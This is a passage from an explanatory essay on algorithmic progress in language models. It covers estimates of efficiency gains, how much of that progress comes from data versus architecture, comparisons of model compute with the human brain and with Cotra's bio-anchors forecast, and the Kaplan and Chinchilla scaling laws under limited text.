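Ho and colleagues describe their estimates of efficiency gains as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. However, test scores also reflect better training data and post-training, so a faster rate of efficiency gains measured by test scores doesn't imply that architectures improved faster.

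A 2026 review in Epoch AI's newsletter found that the available estimates range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their error bars. All of them rely on historical records, and some of the underlying trend lines are based on so few models that they give absurd results, such as 30,000× a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the newsletter and worked on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating for his own earlier work. His best guess is still 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, but that estimate includes gains from data and from later stages of training.

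### An accounting built from separate inventions

Gundlach and colleagues combined the gains from individual inventions to calculate the total gain at 2023 compute levels (about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP). They measured some of these gains in their own experiments and took the rest from other studies.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
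| Better allocation of compute between parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and later refinements | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. If they instead measured the compute each change saves, they would depend on the order in which the changes were counted. For example, if an LSTM needs 3,360 units of compute, switching to the transformer first cuts the requirement to 9.5 units and accounts for 99.7% of the saving. Applying the last row's factor of 2.6 first cuts the requirement to 1,292 units and accounts for 62%. On a logarithmic scale, each factor has the same share in any order, and the transformer's is $\ln 352/\ln 3{,}360$, or 72%.

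Even with logarithms, the architecture's share depends on how each model divides its compute between parameters and data. The LSTM in this comparison already divides it well, while the early transformer follows a flawed rule that developers corrected in 2022. The factor of 3.7 therefore corrects a flaw that the LSTM baseline didn't have. If both models divide their compute well, the gain from the LSTM to the early transformer is a factor of about 1,300, and the architecture's share rises to 88%.

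The total also relies on an LSTM that nobody has trained. It would need about $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match the 2023 transformer, some 400 million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiment. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a far lower total of about 76×, even with generous allowances for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens).

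### The gap between 3,360 and 22,000

The total in this accounting is 6.5 times smaller than Epoch AI's 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small inventions could explain the difference. They leave data and tokenizers out of the total because the published estimates are so uncertain. Those estimates are up to 3× for data and 1.68× for tokenizers. Together, gains of that size would multiply the total by 5 and close most of the gap.

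Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts the tokenizer figure. He thinks it comes from comparing good practice with using an English tokenizer on many languages, a mistake developers would seldom make. He also points out that the accounting omits the inventions that made long contexts practical. These may matter a lot, since Epoch AI's rough calculation found that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

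The gap may also be larger than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with 22,000× for 2012 to 2023, but Epoch AI calculated that figure for the nine years from 2014. If the compute needed had halved every eight months for all eleven years, the figure would be about 93,000×, and the gap would be a factor of 28.

However, both totals are too uncertain for the gap between them to need an explanation. The accounting is so sensitive to the fitted scaling exponents that its range includes 22,000×, and the historical estimate is even less certain. The two figures are compatible, but their ranges are so wide that this doesn't strongly confirm either.

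### Progress relative to which method

If the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute, the rate of progress depends on which method researchers use as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that all use the same methods, including mixture of experts, but are trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers without mixture of experts stays at 2×, which gives a rate of progress of 0%.

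Both rates are correct. The 63% is the rate at which the LSTM would have fallen behind if developers had kept using it. It doesn't mean next year's methods will train the same model with less compute, because in this example the methods never change.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how this can mislead economists. They often assume that capability is efficiency times compute, $C = A \cdot T$, and calculate efficiency as $C/T$. But suppose the true relation is

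$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

so that better methods help only when there is enough compute to use them. If $A$ stays at 1,000 while compute rises from 10 to 1,000, the calculated efficiency $C/T$ rises from 10 to 1,000. An economist would see a hundredfold improvement in methods when none had occurred. The paper presents this as an extreme case. It also says that Gundlach and colleagues show conclusively that the usual model is wrong, which is too strong for results that depend on fitting curves to small LSTMs.

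Byrnes uses the same reasoning to call Epoch AI's rate mostly an artifact of its method. His argument relies entirely on the work of Gundlach and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence. One comparison in Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that the artifact doesn't account for all of the rate. OpenAI's GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are both transformers and took about the same amount of compute to train, so a growing advantage over LSTMs can't explain why gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on the MMLU exam. The difference implies an improvement of 2× to 5× a year.

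### Better data as the main source of progress

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that most of the improvement comes from training data. As Epoch AI's newsletter summarises his case, developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay a great deal for data, and Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of more than \$1 billion.

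Synthetic data can save a lot of compute through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

Ho finds the argument plausible but isn't sure it can explain the size of the estimates, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. The argument also depends on how performance is measured. Byrnes expects better data to improve test scores and performance in applications, but not perplexity. The 2024 study measured perplexity on fixed collections of text, so data aimed at exams and coding should have little effect on its estimate. Millidge's view fits estimates based on test scores better than it fits this one.

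An experiment published in September 2026 directly separated the effects of data from those of methods. The researchers took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each of seven stages between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with every combination of recipe and dataset. Each recipe specified an architecture, an optimizer and other training settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

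With a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newest dataset gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains. The researchers report a joint improvement of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, which is less than the 44× that multiplying the two gains would give. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined refinements to the transformer.

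The oldest recipe in the experiment, GPT-2, is already a transformer, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. Its result for recipes is compatible with a large gain from that switch followed by small gains from refinements. The estimate for data depends on which tests the researchers used. Some of the newer datasets contain text filtered to improve model performance, and a dataset rich in code, patents and scientific papers did worse than plain web pages from 2019, probably because training on ordinary English prose helps more on these tests. The researchers also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from more varied text.

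They argue that work on models was still important, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and communication between chips can slow training down. Many inventions removed these obstacles without reducing the FLOP needed for a given result at small scale.

The same point applies to the transformer itself. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, and that this growth improved performance more than algorithms did. But the team notes that its 9.6× estimate could understate the transformer's importance if the architecture made it easier to use that compute. An LSTM's sequential steps would have made such large training runs very slow, and a method that divides progress between "compute" and "algorithms" doesn't credit the transformer with avoiding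 this slowdown.

### Five kinds of progress

Byrnes proposes to stop looking for a single rate and divides progress into five kinds:

| Kind of progress | Byrnes's estimate of its effect |
|---|---|
| Changes to the learning method, such as architecture and optimizer | The transformer, then perhaps another 10× since 2018 |
| Methods that make long contexts practical | Very important, but he has no figure |
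| Better use of particular hardware | Large at first, then limited by a ceiling |
| Better data, including distillation | Important, but he has no general figure |
| New abilities, such as reasoning at length or handling images | Not measurable as efficiency |

Byrnes's estimate of a 10× gain since 2018 amounts to about 30% a year. It is more a judgement than a measurement, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. He originally put the figure at 3× to 5×, excluding the correction to how developers allocate compute, and raised it after commenters pointed to inventions he had missed.

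Byrnes checked his division against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost \$73, compared with about \$43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a reduction of about 600×. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning methods 5×, better use of hardware 2.5× and better data 8×, which multiply to 600. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show that his account is possible but don't test it. In both his estimates and the September 2026 experiment, data played a larger role than changes to the model since GPT-2.

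Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a much higher figure in 2025. He guessed that better methods and better use of hardware were worth about 4× a year, and said that leading companies regularly find new improvements. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its hardware utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They could call that a 1.5× gain, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% utilisation would be counting it twice. But Amodei also knows about methods that Anthropic has never published, while Byrnes and Gundlach and colleagues can only count public ones.

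## Comparisons with the human brain and with earlier forecasts

Forecasting when AI will reach some level of ability requires estimating both how much computation that level takes and how fast progress will be. In 2020, the best-known forecast based its estimate of the computation mainly on the human brain. Since then, language models have learned to write essays and working code while using much less computation per second than the brain does by most estimates, which is one reason people call transformers surprisingly efficient.

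### How much computation the brain does

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) tries to estimate an amount of computation that would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker interested in when advanced AI might arrive, and consulted more than 30 experts.

The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between neurons. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between neurons. He thinks each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals cross synapses every second. If modeling each signal's effect takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the estimate for the whole brain is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second. He thinks the computation for learning and for slower chemical signals probably fits within that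 range too.

Carlsmith checked his main range against computer vision. An image classifier uses about $10^9$ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that rate takes $10^{10}$ FLOP per second. Suppose the classifier does 1% of what the visual cortex does, and that doing this share as well as a person would take 100 times as much computation. The visual cortex would then need $10^{14}$ FLOP per second. It has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP per second. Carlsmith admits that he more or less made up the two adjustments, and he treats the result only as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low.

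The brain runs on about 20 watts. Because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, an ideal computer with the same power supply could do at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ ordinary FLOP per second. This suggests a ceiling on the brain's computation, but not a strict one, since the brain may not do anything resembling a FLOP.

Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than $10^{21}$. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better builder might use far fewer. A machine that matched people with $10^{13}$ FLOP per second would therefore be consistent with his estimate.

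### From the brain to a training budget

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she assumed that such a model would use about $10^{16}$ FLOP to do what a person does in one second. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the possibility that the architectures of 2020 were less sophisticated than the brain.

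She then estimated the number of parameters from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, which typically use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. She thought processing 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would match human speed. Her central estimate was $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, similar to the number of synapses in the brain.

Her formula for training compute is

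$$\text{Training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the FLOP used per second of human-speed thinking and $P$ is the number of parameters. The term $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of examples the model needs, which grows with its size. $H$, the horizon length, is roughly how many seconds the model has to think or act before it learns how well it did. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second, while learning to run a company might have a horizon of years.

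A commenter on Cotra's later *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the report's median number of examples as 22 trillion. Training then takes $10^{16} \times 30 \times 2.2 \times 10^{13}$, or about $7 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, with a horizon of 30 seconds, and about $7 \times 10^{36}$ FLOP with a horizon of a year. Cotra's own medians ranged from about $10^{31}$ FLOP for short horizons to $10^{38}$ for long ones, and she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

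Cotra also considered a "lifetime anchor", which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines as the brain's total computation from birth to age 32. At $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for $10^9$ seconds, the total is $10^{24}$ FLOP. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher, about $10^{28}$ FLOP, and she gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. One reason to adjust the estimate upward is that human inventions are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature.

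The model combined all the anchors with trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. According to Karnofsky's summary in *Forecasting transformative AI*, it gave a probability of more than 10% for transformative AI by 2036 and about 50% by 2055.

### What the forecast got wrong

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reports the change in her median date. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence that training with short horizons would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress. None of these is specifically about the transformer's efficiency.

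In the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected compute efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's estimate for the following years was 200% a year. She relied on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed halved every 16 months, and assumed a slower rate for transformative AI. She warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

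Effective compute is compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Alexander says the forecast implied that effective compute would grow 3.6× a year, but that it actually grew 10.7× a year. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600× and 140,000×, a difference of about 230×. Faster algorithmic progress than forecast accounts for a factor of 65, and faster growth in compute accounts for the remaining factor of 3.5. When the writer John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the model's median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

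Cotra underestimated how fast developers would improve on the methods of 2020, but this doesn't show that she underestimated the transformer. Her forecast started in 2020, when language-model developers had already switched from LSTMs to transformers, and her formula for training data relied on Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws for transformers, so her starting point already included the transformer's gain over the LSTM. Historical studies suggest that better data was a large part of the improvement she underestimated. The 200% is one of the disputed historical estimates, so the size of her error is uncertain.

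The estimate of required compute might also be wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, says this estimate is the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It also attributes much of the recent speed-up to models that reason at length before answering, which Cotra's forecast didn't include. A commenter replies that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it matters less in the long run than bigger training runs do.

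Nobody can yet check the requirement directly, because there is no agreement that transformative AI exists. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train, 20,000 times less than Cotra's median for short horizons. If models not much bigger turn out to be transformative, her requirement was far too high. Useful models at this scale are weaker evidence against her, because she expected in 2020 that models trained with short horizons could handle customer service and routine coding.

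Cotra had a weak basis for judging how networks compare with the brain. In a comment that Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph notes that she estimated human designs to be about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He points out that most of her comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contain almost no information about the neural networks of 2020. An expectation formed this way is easy to beat, and we learn little about the transformer in particular from beating it.

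### Computation in running and training

A mixture-of-experts model with 49 billion active parameters uses about $10^{11}$ FLOP per token, at 2 FLOP per active parameter. At ten tokens per second, which is faster than people speak or read, it uses about $10^{12}$ FLOP per second, a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

Training gives the opposite result. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as a brain does in its first 32 years, if the brain does $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Both ratios vary enormously within the range Carlsmith finds plausible:

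| Brain's FLOP per second | Brain's rate divided by the model's | Brain's FLOP over $10^9$ seconds | Grok 4's training compute divided by the brain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 10 | $10^{22}$ | 50,000 |
| $10^{15}$ | 1,000 | $10^{24}$ | 500 |
| $10^{17}$ | 100,000 | $10^{26}$ | 5 |

The brain also sees, moves a body and keeps learning, and Carlsmith's estimate covers all of this as well as language. If the areas most involved in language do a tenth of the brain's computation, the model's compute advantage when running falls from 1,000× to 100× at the central estimate and disappears at the lowest one. The training comparison also becomes ten times less favourable to the model.

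Tokens per second is a rough way to compare a model's speed with a person's, because models often write long chains of reasoning. If a model writes 100,000 tokens to solve a problem that takes a person ten minutes, it uses about $10^{16}$ FLOP, leaving out the part of attention that grows with text length. The brain uses $6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP in those ten minutes, so the model's advantage is only 60×.

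Even so, the comparison surprised some people early on. Karnofsky noted in 2021 that GPT-3 seemed fairly close to a person who puts at most a second of thought into each word, although by Cotra's measure it was less than 1% of the size of a human brain.

### Parameters and synapses

In the best-known argument based on size, neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person despite having perhaps a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain. He suggested that backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each parameter contributes to the error, might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. A participant in an online debate about AI timelines estimated that one parameter is worth ten to a hundred synapses, at least in models trained as long as today's.

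The brain has between 36 and 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters (2.8 trillion). But synapses and parameters work differently. An ordinary transformer uses every parameter on every token, whereas Carlsmith's figures imply that a synapse carries a signal only once every one to ten seconds. The brain may therefore use many rarely active connections where a network uses fewer, more active ones. A synapse also changes over time in ways that a single fixed number can't capture, which is why Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP for each signal.

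Knowledge is a poor measure of how much a connection can store, because people take in so little language. A person takes in roughly 200 million tokens while growing up. At 3.9 bits per token, the rate for a model with a loss of 2.7, that is about 780 million bits. A brain with 100 trillion synapses would therefore have about 130,000 synapses for each bit. Even someone who remembered every word would know far less than a model trained on trillions of tokens, so Hinton's comparison partly measures how much language people and models have taken in.

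Training on more data could also explain why models need fewer parameters than the brain. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* applies the Chinchilla study's argument for smaller models and more data to the brain. An animal can't easily double its training data, because it would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. The brain may therefore have evolved to be much larger than it would need to be if data were plentiful. A developer with plenty of text can get the same performance from a smaller network.

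On this account, the parameter advantage is real, but developers achieve it by training on more data. It doesn't show that an artificial network would outperform a brain of the same size with the same experience.

### How much more models read

*AI Learning Efficiency*, an online essay, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day would hear about 105 million words by the age of four. The essay treats this as an upper limit and estimates that the true figure is at least 10 to 100 times lower. Olmo Hybrid, a fairly small model, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which is 30,000 times the 200 million tokens that a person takes in.

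The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026) that this gap may not be closing. He doubts that developers have made much progress in how well models learn from a given amount of data, and thinks they have mostly broadened and improved the data.

A common reply is that people also learn from their senses. One estimate in the discussion of Cotra's update puts sensory input at a million bits per second, or $10^{15}$ bits over 30 years, far more than the information in any model's training text. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people who lack sight or hearing still develop general intelligence. This suggests that the volume of sensory data doesn't explain why people learn so much from so few words.

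Another reply is that evolution has already trained the brain, so a model's training has to make up for hundreds of millions of years of natural selection as well as a childhood. But the genome's roughly 3 billion base pairs can hold at most 750 megabytes, far too little to set 100 trillion synapses one by one. Evolution could still have supplied good learning rules and a helpful initial structure. That would explain the brain's head start, but not why a model needs so many examples of a new skill even after its general training. A student who can already program needs far fewer examples to learn another programming language.

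The brain's size might also explain the gap, since larger models learn more from each token. Merrill and colleagues' fit for the Olmo transformer, with shared exponents, gives a way to test this. Suppose the brain were a transformer with 100 trillion parameters, trained on 200 million tokens:

$$L = 1.569 + \frac{71.8}{(10^{14})^{0.22}} + \frac{94.9}{(2 \times 10^{8})^{0.22}} = 1.569 + 0.060 + 1.416 = 3.05$$

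By the same formula, a transformer with 1 billion parameters would reach this loss after about 4 billion tokens. Adding parameters to the larger model without limit would reduce its loss by only 0.06 more, because nearly all of its avoidable error comes from the shortage of data. The calculation extends the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, but taken at face value, it implies that a transformer the size of a brain would still learn poorly from a human amount of text, so people must learn in some other way or from something besides text.

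People also choose what to learn by asking questions and practising what they find difficult, and they follow lessons that go from easy to hard. A model in its main stage of training mostly reads what developers have collected. Commenters on Cotra's update suggest that this difference explains part of the human advantage. If so, better selection and ordering of data could narrow the gap without a new architecture.

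### Architecture, training method or data

Most of the transformer's apparent advantage over the brain would remain if another architecture replaced it. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that, at 2023 scale, an LSTM would need 352 times as much training compute as the early transformer to perform as well. If the LSTM's parameters and training tokens grew by the same factor, each would increase about $\sqrt{352}$, or 19, times. An LSTM replacing the model with 49 billion active parameters would then use about $2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per second, still 50 times less than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. A hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers would do about as well as the transformer, or slightly better.

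The advantage per parameter is even less specific to transformers. Recurrent networks can store as many bits per parameter as transformers in tests with synthetic data, so if a parameter holds more information than a synapse, that is probably true of trained networks in general.

All these networks learn by backpropagation, which fits Hinton's explanation. But nobody has trained a language model of comparable size by a different method on the same data, so the effect of the learning algorithm can't be separated from the effect of the trillions of tokens. Compared with the brain, backpropagation as developers use it may also fit more into each parameter but learn less from each token.

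The transformer's clearest contribution is indirect, in that its parallel training made it practical to learn from trillions of tokens. Linear recurrent layers now allow this too.

Testing people and models on material that is new to both would distinguish learning ability from prior reading more clearly than counting synapses does. Researchers could invent a programming language, give both the same manual and exercises, and measure how many examples each needs to write correct programs. Running the test on transformers and hybrids trained on the same data would show whether architecture affects the gap between people and models.

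## How the architecture interacts with growing compute and limited data

Language models need far more text to learn from than people do. This mattered little while developers could collect more text as their compute grew, but compute now grows much faster than the supply of text. An architecture that needs less compute doesn't necessarily need less text, so a shortage of text could change how much the transformer's advantages matter.

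### Dividing a compute budget between parameters and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Because $C \approx 6ND$, doubling the number of parameters halves the number of training tokens the developer can afford. To find the best division, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. This is the Chinchilla study, and its formula for loss is

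$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As in the Olmo fits, $E$ is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited training. Substituting $D = C/(6N)$ and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, 1% more parameters would therefore lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. If extra parameters helped more, the developer could do better by training a larger model on less text. Combining this condition with the budget gives

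$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute.

The constants in the original study were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods pointed to about 20. The fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula, which again gives about 20, is

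$$L(N,D) = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The gap is only 0.03, but by the same formula, a budget divided well between parameters and tokens could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Chinchilla also scored more than 7 percentage points higher on the MMLU exam.

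### How the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules diverge

Before the Chinchilla study, the standard advice came from Kaplan and colleagues, who found that the best model size grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$, and the number of tokens only as $C^{0.27}$. A developer following their rule with ten times the compute would train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text.

The table compares the Kaplan rule with the corrected Chinchilla formula. The last column gives the compute the Kaplan split uses divided by the compute the best split would need to reach the same loss.

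| Budget | Kaplan: parameters, tokens | Chinchilla: parameters, tokens | Excess compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ FLOP | 270 million, 6.2 billion | 260 million, 6.4 billion | 1.0× |
| $10^{21}$ FLOP | 7.8 billion, 21 billion | 2.8 billion, 60 billion | 1.4× |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 220 billion, 74 billion | 29 billion, 570 billion | 3.9× |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 6.5 trillion, 260 billion | 310 billion, 5.3 trillion | 17× |

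The two rules give the same result at $10^{19}$ FLOP, so small experiments showed little sign of the later waste. Nobody knows how much compute developers lost this way. Gundlach and colleagues, who count the correction as algorithmic progress, note that it is unclear which rule many developers followed.

Kaplan and colleagues' own results contained an early sign of trouble. Their measurements of overfitting (memorising the training text at the expense of performance on new text) implied that data should grow with compute as $C^{0.54}$, twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as their rule for dividing compute allowed. They calculated that the two results would contradict each other at roughly $10^{24}$ FLOP and concluded that their laws must break down by then. The exponent of 0.54 turned out to be close to the one in the Chinchilla rule.

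Hoffmann and colleagues partly blame the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues planned every schedule for about 130 billion tokens, so measurements taken earlier in a run understated what a shorter run could achieve with a schedule matched to its length. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) closely reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result by copying their schedule and batch size. That schedule raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.57 billion tokens, which is a large part of a short run.

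In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models, without new training runs. They kept to the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied and, like them, left the embedding table out of the parameter count. The simulated models gave an exponent close to 0.73, so studying small models and leaving out embedding parameters is enough to produce most of the disagreement between the two scaling laws.

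The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is fairly robust within the range of the original experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it hardly changed under different interpretations of the models' sizes, which differed by up to 15.2%. But it is less secure at large scale. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show that the Chinchilla formula errs when a model has very little or very much text for its size, because it adds the two errors as if they were independent. They raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power $k$:

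$$L = E + \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{k}$$

This reduced the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7% in their own set of 134 training runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another team's data. At the scale of the largest current models, the two formulas give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of up to 100, so the last row of the table above could be far off.

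### Why developers train smaller models on more text

Developers now train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo Hybrid, for example, was trained on about 860. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla rule minimises loss for a given training budget and does not account for the cost of running the model.

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a smaller model saves compute whenever someone uses it. By the corrected formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters could reach the same loss if it trained on 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take $7.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP instead of $5.9 \times 10^{23}$, but the smaller model would then use 70 billion fewer FLOP per token. It would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users.

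This substitution has a limit. By this formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla, because its size alone would cause too much error. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana et al., 2024) found that the formula couldn't fit both the paper's larger models and a 150-million-parameter model trained for a very long time, and concluded that existing scaling laws may overestimate the benefit of more data in such long training runs.

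This practice also makes developers run short of text sooner. In the example above, the developer uses 2.6 times as much text to get a model that is cheaper to run but no better.

### Which improvements still help when text is scarce

An architecture can improve any of the constants in the loss formula, and a shortage of text changes which of them matter. Take a budget of $10^{23}$ FLOP with plenty of text, and then suppose that compute grows a hundredfold while the text stays the same. If the developer spends all the extra compute on parameters, the model grows from 29 billion to 2.9 trillion. The table shows how much the loss would fall with each improvement:

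| Improvement | Plenty of text, $10^{23}$ FLOP | Same text, $10^{25}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ is 10% lower | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| $B$ is 10% lower | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Half the FLOP per parameter | 0.025 | 0.005 |

When text is plentiful, lowering either $A$ or $B$ helps about as much as having a third more compute. When text is scarce, lowering $B$ keeps its full value, while the other improvements lose about four-fifths of theirs. The developer's model is already so large that its size causes little error, so making it larger or reducing the compute it needs helps less.

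Savings in arithmetic therefore stand to lose the most value when text runs short. The xLSTM's lead over the transformer seems to come mostly from such savings, whereas the Olmo hybrid's main measured difference was a lower $B$. If both results hold at larger scale, the hybrid's lead should last longer than the xLSTM's.

The transformer's own lead over the LSTM is harder to classify, because Gundlach and colleagues increased parameters and tokens together. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the transformer's steeper slope comes from a higher $\alpha$ or a higher $\beta$. If it comes from $\alpha$, a developer with enough compute could close the gap by making the LSTM very large, but if it comes from $\beta$, an LSTM trained on the same text could stay behind however much compute the developer added.

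### How fast compute is outgrowing text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites 2024 estimates that pretraining compute grows 4× a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3%. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for about twice the text, so demand for text would double every year.

By the corrected formula, a budget of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would require about 36 trillion tokens. If developers had 100 trillion usable tokens and budgets kept growing at this rate, a single pass through the text would no longer be enough after about a year and a half. With 1,000 trillion tokens, that point would come after about five years. Both figures for the stock of text are illustrative, because the usable amount depends on how strictly developers filter text and how much private text they can buy. But at this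 rate of growth, a tenfold error in the stock changes the date by only about three and a half years.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that AI progress kept its pace in 2025 because of newer techniques such as reinforcement learning. The essay includes no measurement of the reduction.

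### Reading the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that this helps, with diminishing returns. They replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

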